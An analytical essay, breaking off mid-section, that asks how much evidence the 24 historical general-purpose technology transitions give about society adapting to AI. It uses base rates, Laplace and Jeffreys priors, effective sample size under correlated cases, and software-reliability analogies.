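# How much evidence past technology transitions give about AI: small samples and cases that are not independent

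## The argument from past technologies and the cases it counts

A general-purpose technology has many uses, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions across the economy. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and many economists now put artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. This classification often comes with a forecast that societies will probably come through AI because they came through the adoption of writing, printing, the railway and the computer, sometimes with a great deal of upheaval. How much confidence that record can support depends partly on how many cases it contains and how independent they are. It contains a few dozen at most, more than half of them recent, and many grew out of one another.

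The IMF (2025), the International Monetary Fund, offers a recent and careful version of the argument. Railways and steam power in the 19th century, and information technology in the late 20th, raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those that now surround AI. Yet two hundred years of technological waves have not brought ever-rising unemployment, and the IMF takes this as a reason to be wary of extreme predictions. That is a claim about jobs. The argument that optimists make in wider debates about AI covers much more ground, and in its plainest form it runs:

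1. Societies adapted to every earlier general-purpose technology.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. So societies will probably adapt to AI.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the next case could break the pattern. Whether the record justifies the "probably" in the conclusion depends on how many cases it contains, how closely AI resembles them, and how independent they are of one another.

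### What the terms mean

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought general-purpose technologies into growth theory in the 1990s. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, gives the usual three-part test: the technology affects productivity across many industries, keeps getting better and cheaper, and leads to new products and processes in the industries that use it.

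*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a 2018 review by the economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, sets a stricter test with six characteristics. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, and it makes possible many others that would have been unfeasible without it. Some of those go on to transform economic, social and political life. It has a wide array of applications and no close substitutes, and it starts out crude. The requirement about substitutes excludes trivial cases. The historian Alexander Field had objected that a felt-tipped pen is "general-purpose" too, and the three economists reply that it has many substitutes as a writing tool.

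Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that requirement because, they say, almost every technology on anyone's list has some substitute. Their example is gas and electricity, which competed hard for the household market in the 1930s. Gas could replace electricity in a cooker, but nothing could replace it in a computer, so whether electricity has a substitute depends on whether one looks at one use or all of them together.

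A *transition* is the period in which a society takes up a general-purpose technology and reorganises around it. The reorganisation can change how a society is governed. Lipsey (2009), in *Economic growth related to mutually interdependent institutions and technology*, describes how writing made possible a capital-intensive, irrigated agriculture in Mesopotamia that needed central decisions about investment. The priesthood built the institutions to make those decisions, including regular taxes and bookkeeping. Bronze then allowed a large, drilled army with bronze spears and shields to surround and destroy a smaller one with few losses of its own, so city-states grew into empires, and kings slowly displaced the priests. The transition to computers was less dramatic. Computers added little to productivity while firms still ran on paper records and word of mouth, and the gains came as firms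 rebuilt their management and production around them.

Each transition counts as one case. The outcome is *adaptation*, meaning that society kept functioning and people kept control of its main institutions. A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone compares a new case to, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If a surgeon has performed an operation 200 times and 190 of the patients recovered, the 200 operations are the reference class for the next patient and the base rate of recovery is 95 percent. The next patient may differ from the earlier ones, and the surgeon may know this.

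*Independence* needs a fuller explanation because most of the later disagreement depends on it. Suppose a pollster wants to know how a town feels about a planned bypass and has time to ask two people. If they are strangers from different streets, the second answer adds about as much information as the first. If they are husband and wife, it adds much less, because they have discussed the road with each other and it will run past the same house.

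Two cases are independent if, once the underlying rate is known, learning the outcome of one doesn't change the estimate for the other. The condition about the rate matters because a pollster who knows nothing about a town learns something about every resident from the first answer, even if the residents are independent. Suppose the pollster already knows that 60 percent of the town favours a bypass. Hearing that one resident favours it leaves the estimate for a stranger across town at 60 percent, but might raise the estimate for the resident's spouse to 85 percent. The spouses' answers are then dependent, and a pollster who ignores this will report too much certainty.

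Technologies can also depend on one another, which means they are not independent cases. Bekar and colleagues note that electricity helped enable the electronic computer, which in turn enabled the Internet. A society that had come through the arrival of electricity was perhaps already well placed to come through the other two.

### The list of 24

The reference class usually comes from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005). *Economic Transformations*, their economic history of how technology transformed the West over the past 10,000 years, lists 24 general-purpose technologies. Online copies of the list differ. Some include money among the early entries, and at least one of these keeps the total at 24 by dropping nanotechnology. Others add AI at the end, which counts AI as a precedent for itself. The version below leaves out money and AI and keeps nanotechnology, which Bekar and colleagues still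 named as an emerging general-purpose technology in 2018.

| No. | Technology | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC |
| 2 | Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC |
| 3 | Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC |
| 4 | Wheel | 4000–3000 BC |
| 5 | Writing | 3400–3200 BC |
| 6 | Bronze | 2800 BC |
| 7 | Iron | 1200 BC |
| 8 | Water wheel | Early Middle Ages |
| 9 | Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century |
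| 10 | Printing | 16th century |
| 11 | Steam engine | Late 18th century |
| 12 | Factory system | Late 18th century |
| 13 | Railway | Mid-19th century |
| 14 | Iron steamship | Mid-19th century |
| 15 | Internal combustion engine | Late 19th century |
| 16 | Electricity | Late 19th century |
| 17 | Motor vehicle | 20th century |
| 18 | Airplane | 20th century |
| 19 | Mass production | 20th century |
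| 20 | Computer | 20th century |
| 21 | Lean production | 20th century |
| 22 | Internet | 20th century |
| 23 | Biotechnology | 20th century |
| 24 | Nanotechnology | 21st century |

A few entries are ways of organising work, not machines. Lean production, for instance, is the system of design, manufacture and sales that Toyota and other Japanese carmakers developed after the Second World War, when their home market was too small for American-style mass production.

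Fourteen of the 24 cases fall after 1750 (thirteen in the version that replaces nanotechnology with money), in the last 2.5 percent of the roughly 11,000 years the table covers. Before 1750 a new case appears about once every thousand years, and afterwards about once every twenty. The later cases are the first place to look for dependence between cases, because several of those transitions were under way in the same countries at the same time.

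The dates given for these technologies are necessarily imprecise. Bekar and colleagues argue that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge and rarely has a definite date of arrival or departure. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but when it became one is debatable. End dates are even harder to set. One well-known comparison dates electricity from 1894 to 1930, although a great many later inventions depend on it.

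This makes it hard to say which transitions are complete. Carlaw and Lipsey (2011), in *Sustained endogenous growth driven by structured and evolving general purpose technologies*, suggest a workable criterion. They describe writing and electricity as fully assimilated because both still matter a great deal but no longer disrupt the structure of the economy as they did while spreading. They think full diffusion typically takes many decades. Ruttan, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, gives a lag of around 40 years between the invention of the dynamo or the computer and its effect on productivity, which is only one part of a transition.

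By this standard, too little time has passed for the last two entries, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Ruttan wrote in 2008 that biotechnology seemed poised to become important in the first decades of this century, and ten years later Bekar and colleagues were still calling both technologies "emerging". The institutions were also unsettled. Lipsey noted that choosing a child's sex was legal in the United States but illegal in Canada, that it was difficult to decide what should be patentable, and that nanotechnology would no doubt raise similar problems.

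The Internet is a doubtful case because it came into general use only in the 1990s and social media are still changing how politics works. Even the computer could be challenged, since AI runs on computers. If a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, AI might be a late stage of the computer's transition rather than a new case. A strict count would therefore stop at 22, 21, or possibly 20. No failure has been recorded among the doubtful entries, so removing them shortens the run without changing the base rate.

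### Taking the list and the outcome as given

Accepting the list of 24 as it stands and coding every entry as "adapted" gives a base rate of adaptation of 24 out of 24. This isolates the statistical question, but both the list and the coding are open to dispute.

Which technologies belong on the list is partly a matter of taste. Mokyr (2006), an economic historian who admired the book, asked why the wheel qualifies when the pulley, the lever and the ball bearing do not, and why the screw is missing although almost every mechanical device uses it. He also thought the factory system too vague to count as a technique. The laser has the six characteristics that Bekar and colleagues now use to define a general-purpose technology, but it is not among the 24. Ruttan adds nuclear power, vaccines and plant breeding. Other scholars accept only two or three cases since the Industrial Revolution: steam,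 electrification and, with less agreement, information technology. Bekar and colleagues prefer the longer list because they want to study how such technologies interact, which a class of two or three would hide. That is a good reason for a theorist of growth, but a list chosen to bring out the interactions between its members is unlikely to give a forecaster independent cases.

An economist's category also may not be the right reference class for this forecast. Field doubted that steam, electricity and computing had enough in common to be treated as one kind of thing. Bekar and colleagues reply that the category has proved useful in models of economic growth. It may well have, but their six characteristics concern how a technology spreads and what it makes possible, not how dangerous it is or how hard it is to control. Danger and control would be hard to ignore in the case of nuclear power,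 which Ruttan includes but the list of 24 omits.

The coding is even more open to dispute. The three-masted ship carried world trade, and Bekar and colleagues say it also made possible the European colonisation of the Americas, Australia, and parts of Africa and Asia. It carried enslaved people from West Africa to the colonies. Whole societies subjected to colonisation or the slave trade lost control of their institutions, and some stopped functioning. "Adapted" fairly describes Portugal or England, but it describes all the societies the ship affected only if "people kept control" means that some people somewhere did. Bronze raises the same difficulty, since the city-states that fell to the new armies also count as societies. Coding outcomes society by society would produce a much longer table that includes failures.

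The way technologies are selected may also make the record look better than it is. A technology qualifies for the list by coming into wide use across an economy and staying in use long enough to prompt further inventions. One that wrecked the first society to adopt it might never have got that far. The laser illustrates a milder version of the problem. According to Bekar and colleagues, it spread without much disruption because it fitted the existing structure of the economy. Adding it to the list would add a success from a case in which there was little to adapt to.

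Even if all these objections fail and the record really is 24 out of 24, people draw different conclusions from it. Some consider it strong evidence, because such a run would be surprising if major technologies often overwhelmed the societies that adopted them. Others consider it weak, because cases so closely linked may provide no more information than a handful of independent ones. A third group holds that the record gives no probability for AI at all, because a base rate applies to a new case only if that case belongs in the class, and whether AI does is what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

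## The case that the historical record is strong evidence of adaptation

People who trust the historical record usually make their case with general observations rather than statistics. They argue that societies have adapted to past transitions without a clear exception, that people who raised earlier alarms also insisted this time was different, and that new technologies spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

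Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. That makes it hard to score as a forecast, because part of the adaptation they expect depends on people taking their advice.

### No clear exception

The most detailed recent version of this argument is about jobs. Americans now put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22 percent on average, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. The Economist, in *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), replies that mass unemployment caused by AI would have no precedent, because new technologies have never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long.

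The Economist's main evidence comes from Robert Gordon, an economist who found in 2012 that GDP per person in the world's leading economy had never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year since 1300. Countries that grew faster were catching up with a richer one. The Economist reasons that if the leading economy grows slowly, jobs disappear slowly too. Farming's share of the English workforce has fallen since the 16th century but has never collapsed, and the farm workforce took generations to shrink after the tractor was invented. Faster change needn't hurt workers either. In mid-20th-century America, jobs sometimes shifted between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as they do now, and many people remember the period fondly.

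Britain's Industrial Revolution is the obvious candidate for an exception. Real wages barely moved between 1790 and 1840 while factory owners made vast profits, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. The Economist doubts that machines were to blame. Wages had grown no faster in the half-century before. Steam power was still scarce in 1830, when all of Britain used about 160,000 horsepower of it, roughly what 1,000 modern cars produce. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. The Economist instead blames politicians, because war and tariffs on imported grain pushed up food prices, which hurt workers.

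This defence relies partly on separating the technology from the policies of the day. That is reasonable when asking whether steam engines destroy jobs, but less so when asking whether a society adapted, because a government that makes bread more expensive during an industrial upheaval is one of the institutions being judged. Population growth also explains much of the growth in employment. Even so, Britain doesn't count as a failure in the sense that matters here, since its society kept functioning and people kept control of it.

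Adaptation involves more than jobs. Makrehchi (2025), an engineer at Ontario Tech University, claims that no past transition was a strict singularity and that disruptive shifts eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. But Makrehchi also compares AI to nuclear technology, because its effects may be global and irreversible. Eventual governance is less reassuring if irreversible harm could happen first.

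Some people who write about catastrophe accept part of this argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats history as a substantial reason for caution about catastrophic predictions, and cites the standards and regulators that grew up around aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance. Its reservation is that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI's capabilities grow faster than the means of controlling it.

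### Earlier alarms

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* lists technologies that people once expected to cause mass unemployment but that didn't, including the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, the internet and the cash machine. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, by the pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026), suggests that such forecasts go wrong because people can see which jobs will go but can't picture the ones that will replace them. About nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790, and under 2 percent do now. A farmer who learned in 1790 that machines would one day do this work would have predicted mass idleness. A labourer digging railway cuttings in the 1830s might have foreseen the ruin of the coaching inns, but probably not Thomas Cook and the package holiday.

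The alarm about AI and jobs has so far followed the same pattern. By September 2026 The Economist was reporting that the first effects on employment looked positive, according to Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026). But Transformer points out that the lack of a spike in unemployment is consistent with both an ordinary transition and the early stages of something much more disruptive.

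The false alarms are easy to overrate as evidence. If people raise the alarm over every major technology, an alarm over AI carries almost no information, so the right response is to ignore it and return to the base rate, not to go below it. The false alarms and the 24 successes are also largely the same events, so counting both as evidence counts the record twice.

Some defenders of the record object that their opponents' argument can't be tested. Whenever they cite a base rate, they say, opponents reply that AI is different, and no evidence can count against that reply. The feared system is a future superintelligence, so opponents can say that no existing technology is comparable. If a critic names an obstacle, they can say that enough intelligence will get around it. And since nobody has specified the system in detail, they can claim it differs from any precedent in whatever way the argument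 needs. They dismiss today's AI, which could be compared with the internet or social media, as not yet the real thing. In the defenders' view, this untestable premise is why people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent. They add that scholars with full archives still disagree about how much the internet added to GDP, so deductions about a system with no precedent deserve even less trust.

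The last point also weakens the defenders' case, because if experts can't agree on what the internet did, it is a less certain success. The wider complaint is fair against a worry with no observable signs, but many worries do have such signs. Someone who expects AI to take over all cognitive work relies on a mechanism that electricity and television never had, and can check the forecast as systems improve. The Economist itself lists what would change the picture for jobs: American GDP per person growing faster than Gordon's 2.5 percent while real wages stay weak, a jump in corporate profits, and heavy job losses across many industries.

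### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly from the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they divide technological change into *invention* (new methods, such as large language models), *innovation* (products that use those methods), *adoption* (the decision to use the products) and finally *diffusion* (when organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology). They expect the transformative effects to take decades, because each stage has its own speed limit and better models lift only some of the limits.

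Safety limits how quickly AI is adopted in risky fields. *Lab vs. Life*, a review that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, repeats their example of a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement had to wait for lessons from driving on real roads. Outside such fields, habit often limits adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

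A follow-up paper, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Time matters to this argument because firms, regulators, professions and users make a long chain of decisions between a new capability and its effect on society, and each decision is a chance to intervene. Doctors, for example, work under malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation, all of which limit how far they can hand decisions to a chatbot.

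The same guide contains evidence that the pace of diffusion can change. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. They offer this as a sign of slow diffusion, but they also say that GPT-5 dramatically increased the use of these models by switching to them automatically. A single product release therefore removed a barrier to their use. Other barriers, such as the rules that keep air traffic control on mid-20th-century technology, may be harder to remove.

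Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI gives people less time to adjust before they get access to it. People who took up the internet in the 1990s often waited years for computers to get cheaper, and learned to use it at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion feel much faster but speeds it up only slightly. Some groups have had less time than others. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that software engineers and AI researchers had been the first who needed to adapt, while he and Kapoor were still writing essays about how lawyers and journalists should prepare.

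Slow diffusion is a reason to think society will keep functioning, because firms and governments will have time to reorganise. It gives less support to the other half of "adaptation", that people will keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for that separately in their guide, saying that people can control AI systems without first solving *alignment*, the problem of giving those systems the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. A reader can accept the decades-long timetable and still reject that claim.

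### Twenty-four independent successes

None of these arguments is quantitative. To see how strong the record could be at best, suppose that all 24 transitions on Lipsey and colleagues' list were successes, that each had the same probability *p* of failure, and that they were independent. The probability of 24 successes is then (1 − *p*)^24. If the failure rate were 50 percent, the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 17 million. At 25 percent it would be about 1 in 1,000, at 10 percent it would be 8 percent, at 3 percent it would be 48 percent, and at 1 percent it would be 79 percent. Under these assumptions, the record nearly rules out high failure rates but is weak evidence for distinguishing a rate of 3 percent from one of 1 percent.

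Getting from here to a probability for the next case takes a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each failure rate seemed before anyone looked at the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Averaged over all those values, the probability of *n* successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). That gives 1/25 for 24 successes and 1/26 for 25. The probability that a 25th success follows the first 24 is the second figure divided by the first:

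(1/26) ÷ (1/25) = 25/26

The probability of failure is therefore 1/26, or about 3.8 percent. This follows from Laplace's *rule of succession*, which puts the probability that the next case fails at (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *f* failures in *n* cases. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Many statisticians prefer a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed, because it leads to the same conclusions whether the problem is set up in probabilities or in odds. It gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1, in proportion to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Using it is like adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the data, so the estimate becomes 0.5/25, or 2 percent.

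Switching from Laplace's prior to the other textbook prior therefore nearly halves the estimate. The record contains no failures, so the only failure in either calculation is the imaginary one that the prior adds, and Laplace's prior adds twice as much as the other.

A third method avoids priors by asking which failure rates the record would make surprising. The usual threshold is 5 percent, so the bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run has exactly a 5 percent chance:

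(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7 percent

If the true failure rate were above about 12 percent, 24 straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. A rate of one in ten is below that threshold, so the record can't exclude it by this standard. Laplace's prior agrees fairly well, giving a 7 percent probability that the true rate is above one in ten. Jeffreys's prior gives about 2 percent.

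The *rule of three* approximates the upper bound as 3/*n* after *n* cases without a failure. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 24 cases it gives 12.5 percent, slightly above the exact bound. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 299 successes without a failure. At the pace since 1750, about one new general-purpose technology every twenty years, the remaining 275 would take about 5,500 years to arrive.

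The figures are also sensitive to the disputes over the list and the coding:

| Record | Laplace estimate | Jeffreys estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 successes, no failures | 3.8% | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| 20 successes, no failures | 4.5% | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| 23 successes, one failure | 7.7% | 6.0% | 18.3% |

Dropping the four most doubtful recent entries changes the estimates little. But recoding a single entry as a failure, such as the three-masted ship because of its effects on colonised societies, doubles Laplace's estimate and triples Jeffreys's. The estimates therefore depend heavily on whether the record has any exceptions.

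### What the holders can reply

The simplest reply is that nobody claimed the chance of failure was tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to put numbers on such risks. They say in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are describing the median outcome, and in the guide they call their core thesis a very weak claim and a historically grounded default. The Economist says that the lack of a precedent doesn't make mass unemployment impossible, and *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), in the same issue, urged governments to lay a safety net. A 3.8 percent chance of failure leaves a 96 percent chance of adaptation, and even the upper bound leaves 88 percent, which is easily enough to support a strong presumption of adaptation.

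This reply succeeds, but it doesn't provide a reason to stop worrying, which optimists often want from the record. Failure rates of 2 percent and 10 percent are both compatible with "societies will probably adapt", but they justify very different spending on precautions when failure means that society stops functioning or people lose control of it.

People who consider the historical record strong evidence of adaptation can also object to the priors. Laplace's prior treats a 90 percent failure rate as just as plausible as a 1 percent rate, which few people who know any history would accept. That criticism is fair, and a more optimistic prior gives a lower estimate of the failure rate. But that estimate then comes almost entirely from the prior. Someone whose prior is equivalent to one failure in 100 imaginary cases starts at 1 percent and, after 24 real successes, ends at 0.8 percent.

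I think their best reply is that a tally of cases leaves out most of what we can learn from history. Historians know a good deal about why societies coped with past technologies. If the reason is that those technologies spread slowly, societies should cope with AI too, as long as it also spreads slowly. The forecast then depends more on that condition than on the number of cases. Narayanan accepts this when he says the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor also acknowledge in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI reaches recursive self-improvement.

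They also now say more openly that their position depends on what institutions do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they see existing institutions as a source of stability. But they say those institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study which reforms would help and to measure how close AI has come to improving itself.

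## The case that the record holds only a handful of independent cases

Laplace's estimate of 3.8 percent and the upper bound of 11.7 percent both assume that the 24 transitions are independent. Sceptics doubt this, because many of the technologies grew out of one another. If the transitions are linked, 24 successes are weaker evidence than 24 unrelated ones would be.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give as much information as the linked ones. The American survey statistician Leslie Kish defined it in 1965 with polls in mind that select people in groups, such as households, rather than individually. For the list of 24 cases, fairly weak links between all of them reduce the effective number to seven or four, and strong links reduce it to two.

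### From 24 cases to a handful

We can score each transition 1 if the society failed to adapt and 0 if it adapted. The average score is the natural estimate of the underlying failure rate, *p*. Each score has a variance of σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), where variance measures how far a quantity tends to stray from its expected value. The lower the variance of the average, the better the estimate.

With *n* independent scores, the variance of the average is σ²/*n*. Now suppose that every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for outcomes that are always the same. Each of the *n* scores still contributes σ² to the variance of the total. In addition, each score is correlated with the *n* − 1 others, which adds *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² turns the variance of the total into the variance of the average:

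Variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *n*² = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. To find how many independent cases would do equally well, divide the actual number by the same factor:

Effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 24 cases this gives 7.3 at a correlation of 0.1, 4.3 at 0.2 and 1.9 at 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.05 cuts the number to 11. Weak correlations have such a large effect because 24 cases contribute only 24 terms of their own but 552 terms for their correlations with each other.

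If the underlying failure rate is 10 percent, a correlation of 0.2 means that learning that one transition failed raises the probability that another failed from 10 to 28 percent, while learning that it succeeded lowers the probability to 8 percent. Someone who proposes 0.2 for the whole list is therefore claiming that, if printing had brought down the societies that adopted it, the estimated probability that the steam engine would do the same should nearly triple. Historians could debate that claim, which is substantial but not absurd.

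Under the same formula, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.2 the limit is five, and the 24 cases already give 4.3. Another 76 transitions, which would take about 1,500 years at the pace since 1750, would raise the figure only to 4.8. The gain is small because averaging cancels out chance differences between cases but not the effect of a cause they all share.

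### Groups and sequences

Giving every pair of cases the same correlation is crude, because it makes the wheel as closely linked to the Internet as electricity is to the computer. Kish's *design effect* allows for a more realistic pattern, in which only cases in the same cluster are correlated. If each cluster contains *m* cases, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, and the effective sample size is *n* divided by that factor.

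Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that a cluster of perfectly correlated observations has an effective size of one, whatever its actual size. If the 24 transitions form four clusters of six, a correlation of 0.5 within clusters leaves 6.9 effective cases, and a correlation of 1 leaves four. The ceiling now applies to each cluster separately, so a transition from an unconnected part of history would add a full case.

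Real clusters would be less tidy. The most obvious one is the fourteen technologies since 1750. Suppose, at the extreme, that those fourteen are perfectly correlated and the ten older ones are independent. The record then holds eleven independent cases, one for the whole modern period and ten from before it. A simple average of the 24 scores would have an effective sample size of only 2.8, because it gives more than half the weight to a single observation. Counting the modern period once would raise the effective sample size to eleven, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 24 percent.

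Sceptics who rely only on the links between modern technologies can't reduce the record to four or five cases. They also need links among the older technologies, or a good reason to leave those out. One such reason is that the ten older cases include bronze and the three-masted ship, whose coding as successes is especially doubtful.

Transitions can also be less correlated the further apart they are in the sequence. If neighbours have correlation *r*, cases two steps apart have *r*², and so on, then the effective sample size is roughly *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 0.5, the 24 cases give about as much information as eight independent ones. The effective sample size has no ceiling in this version, because transitions far apart are almost unrelated and a longer record keeps adding information.

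### What happens to the bound

The simplest way to allow for dependence is to put the effective sample size into the formulas for independent cases. With four cases, for example, the upper bound is the failure rate at which four successes in a row have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^4 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53 percent

The table does the same for other numbers of independent cases. The second column gives how correlated every pair of cases would have to be to reduce 24 cases to about that number.

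| Independent cases | Correlation (ρ) | 95% upper bound | Laplace estimate | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 11.7% | 1/26 (3.8%) | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 35% | 1/9 (11%) | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 53% | 1/6 (17%) | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78% | 1/4 (25%) | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 1/3 (33%) | 25% |

Four successful transitions can't rule out a failure rate even as high as one in two. At that rate, a society would still get through all four about one time in sixteen, which is unlikely but not very surprising. Seven successes would rule out a failure rate of one in two, because a run that long would then happen less than 1 percent of the time, but they wouldn't rule out a rate of one in three.

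The estimates in the last two columns need more caution than the bounds. They assume that AI doesn't share whatever linked the earlier cases, which is disputed. They also depend more on the prior as the number of cases falls. With a single effective case, two thirds of the data behind Laplace's estimate are imaginary cases added by his prior, so the resulting 1/3 comes mainly from starting at 1/2.

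For an optimist who starts from one failure in 100 imaginary cases, removing twenty real cases barely changes the estimated chance of failure, which rises from 0.8 percent to 0.96 percent.

### The trouble with a perfect record

Substituting the effective sample size into these formulas is an approximation, and a rough one when every outcome is a success. The formula for effective sample size describes how much an average varies, but the upper bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. That probability can be very different for two kinds of dependence with the same correlation.

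If the correlation between every pair of transitions is 0.2, the formula gives 4.3 effective cases and an upper bound of 50 percent on the failure rate. In one model that produces the same correlation, some civilisations are sturdier than others. Each has its own failure rate, drawn from a smooth curve around the average (here a beta distribution), and faces its 24 transitions independently at that rate. This model gives an upper bound of 33 percent on the average failure rate.

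Alternatively, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a single common cause decides all 24 outcomes together, and an 80 percent chance that they are independent. The correlation between any two cases is again 0.2. But a perfect record has a probability of at least 0.2 × (1 − *p*), because the common cause could produce all 24 successes. That probability doesn't fall to 5 percent until *p* reaches 75 percent, so the upper bound on *p* is 75 percent.

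The table's bounds are therefore best read as orders of magnitude. The correlation alone isn't enough to determine whether the right figure is 33, 50 or 75 percent, so quoting "53 percent" overstates how much is known about the dependence.

Engineers who test safety software have a similar problem, because they often have to judge a system from a long run of tests without a failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns: *x*, the probability that the software fails a test, and λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of *n* successes in a row is

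(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))^(*n* − 1)

If λ equals *x*, an earlier failure makes no difference to the next test, and the expression reduces to (1 − *x*)^*n*, the formula for independent cases. If λ is 1, the second factor is always 1 and only 1 − *x* remains, so any number of successes counts as one.

The main example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where one target was no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, engineers need between 10,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that the software meets that target. If the tests are fully dependent, software that misses the target could still have up to a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, no matter how many the engineers run.

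The second, more basic difficulty is that we can't tell from a perfect record how strongly its cases are linked. A statistician estimates a correlation by checking whether failures occur together, for instance whether some clusters have many and others have none. A perfect record has no failures to compare. The usual formula for a correlation divides by the variation in the outcomes, which is zero here, so the result is undefined (0/0).

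The same 24 successes are compatible with very different combinations of failure rate and dependence. If the cases are independent and each has a 3 percent chance of failure, the chance of a perfect record is 48 percent. If the cases are completely dependent, so that they all succeed or fail together, a 52 percent chance of failure gives the same result. Someone who saw only the outcomes could not tell whether the risk was low and the cases independent, or the risk was high and all 24 successes came from a single lucky outcome.

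A few failures in the record would help show that its cases are independent. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao find that a run of tests without failures sometimes justifies less confidence in the software than a run with some. One isolated failure among many successes shows that the outcomes don't all move together, so the successes start to count as separate evidence.

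Historians could look for variation in finer measures, such as how long wages stagnated or how many governments fell during each transition. Those outcomes differ between cases, so their correlation could in principle be measured. But that would be a correlation between degrees of disruption, and complete failures might not be correlated to the same extent.

The value of ρ therefore has to come from historical argument about what the transitions had in common and how far each one helped bring about the next. Until someone makes that argument, the claim that the record holds only "a handful of independent cases" rests on an assumed value of ρ. The effective number of cases falls below five only if the correlation across the whole list is above about 0.17. Sceptics who assume such a figure need to defend it, as do optimists who assume zero.

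### Why the standard repairs fail

Economists often work with linked observations, such as workers in the same state or pupils in the same class, and their standard correction seems not to require knowing ρ. A *standard error* is the typical size of the error in an estimate. A researcher calculates a *cluster-robust* standard error by sorting the observations into clusters, assuming that different clusters are independent, and allowing any kind of dependence within each one. The researcher then uses the differences between clusters to measure how uncertain the estimate is.

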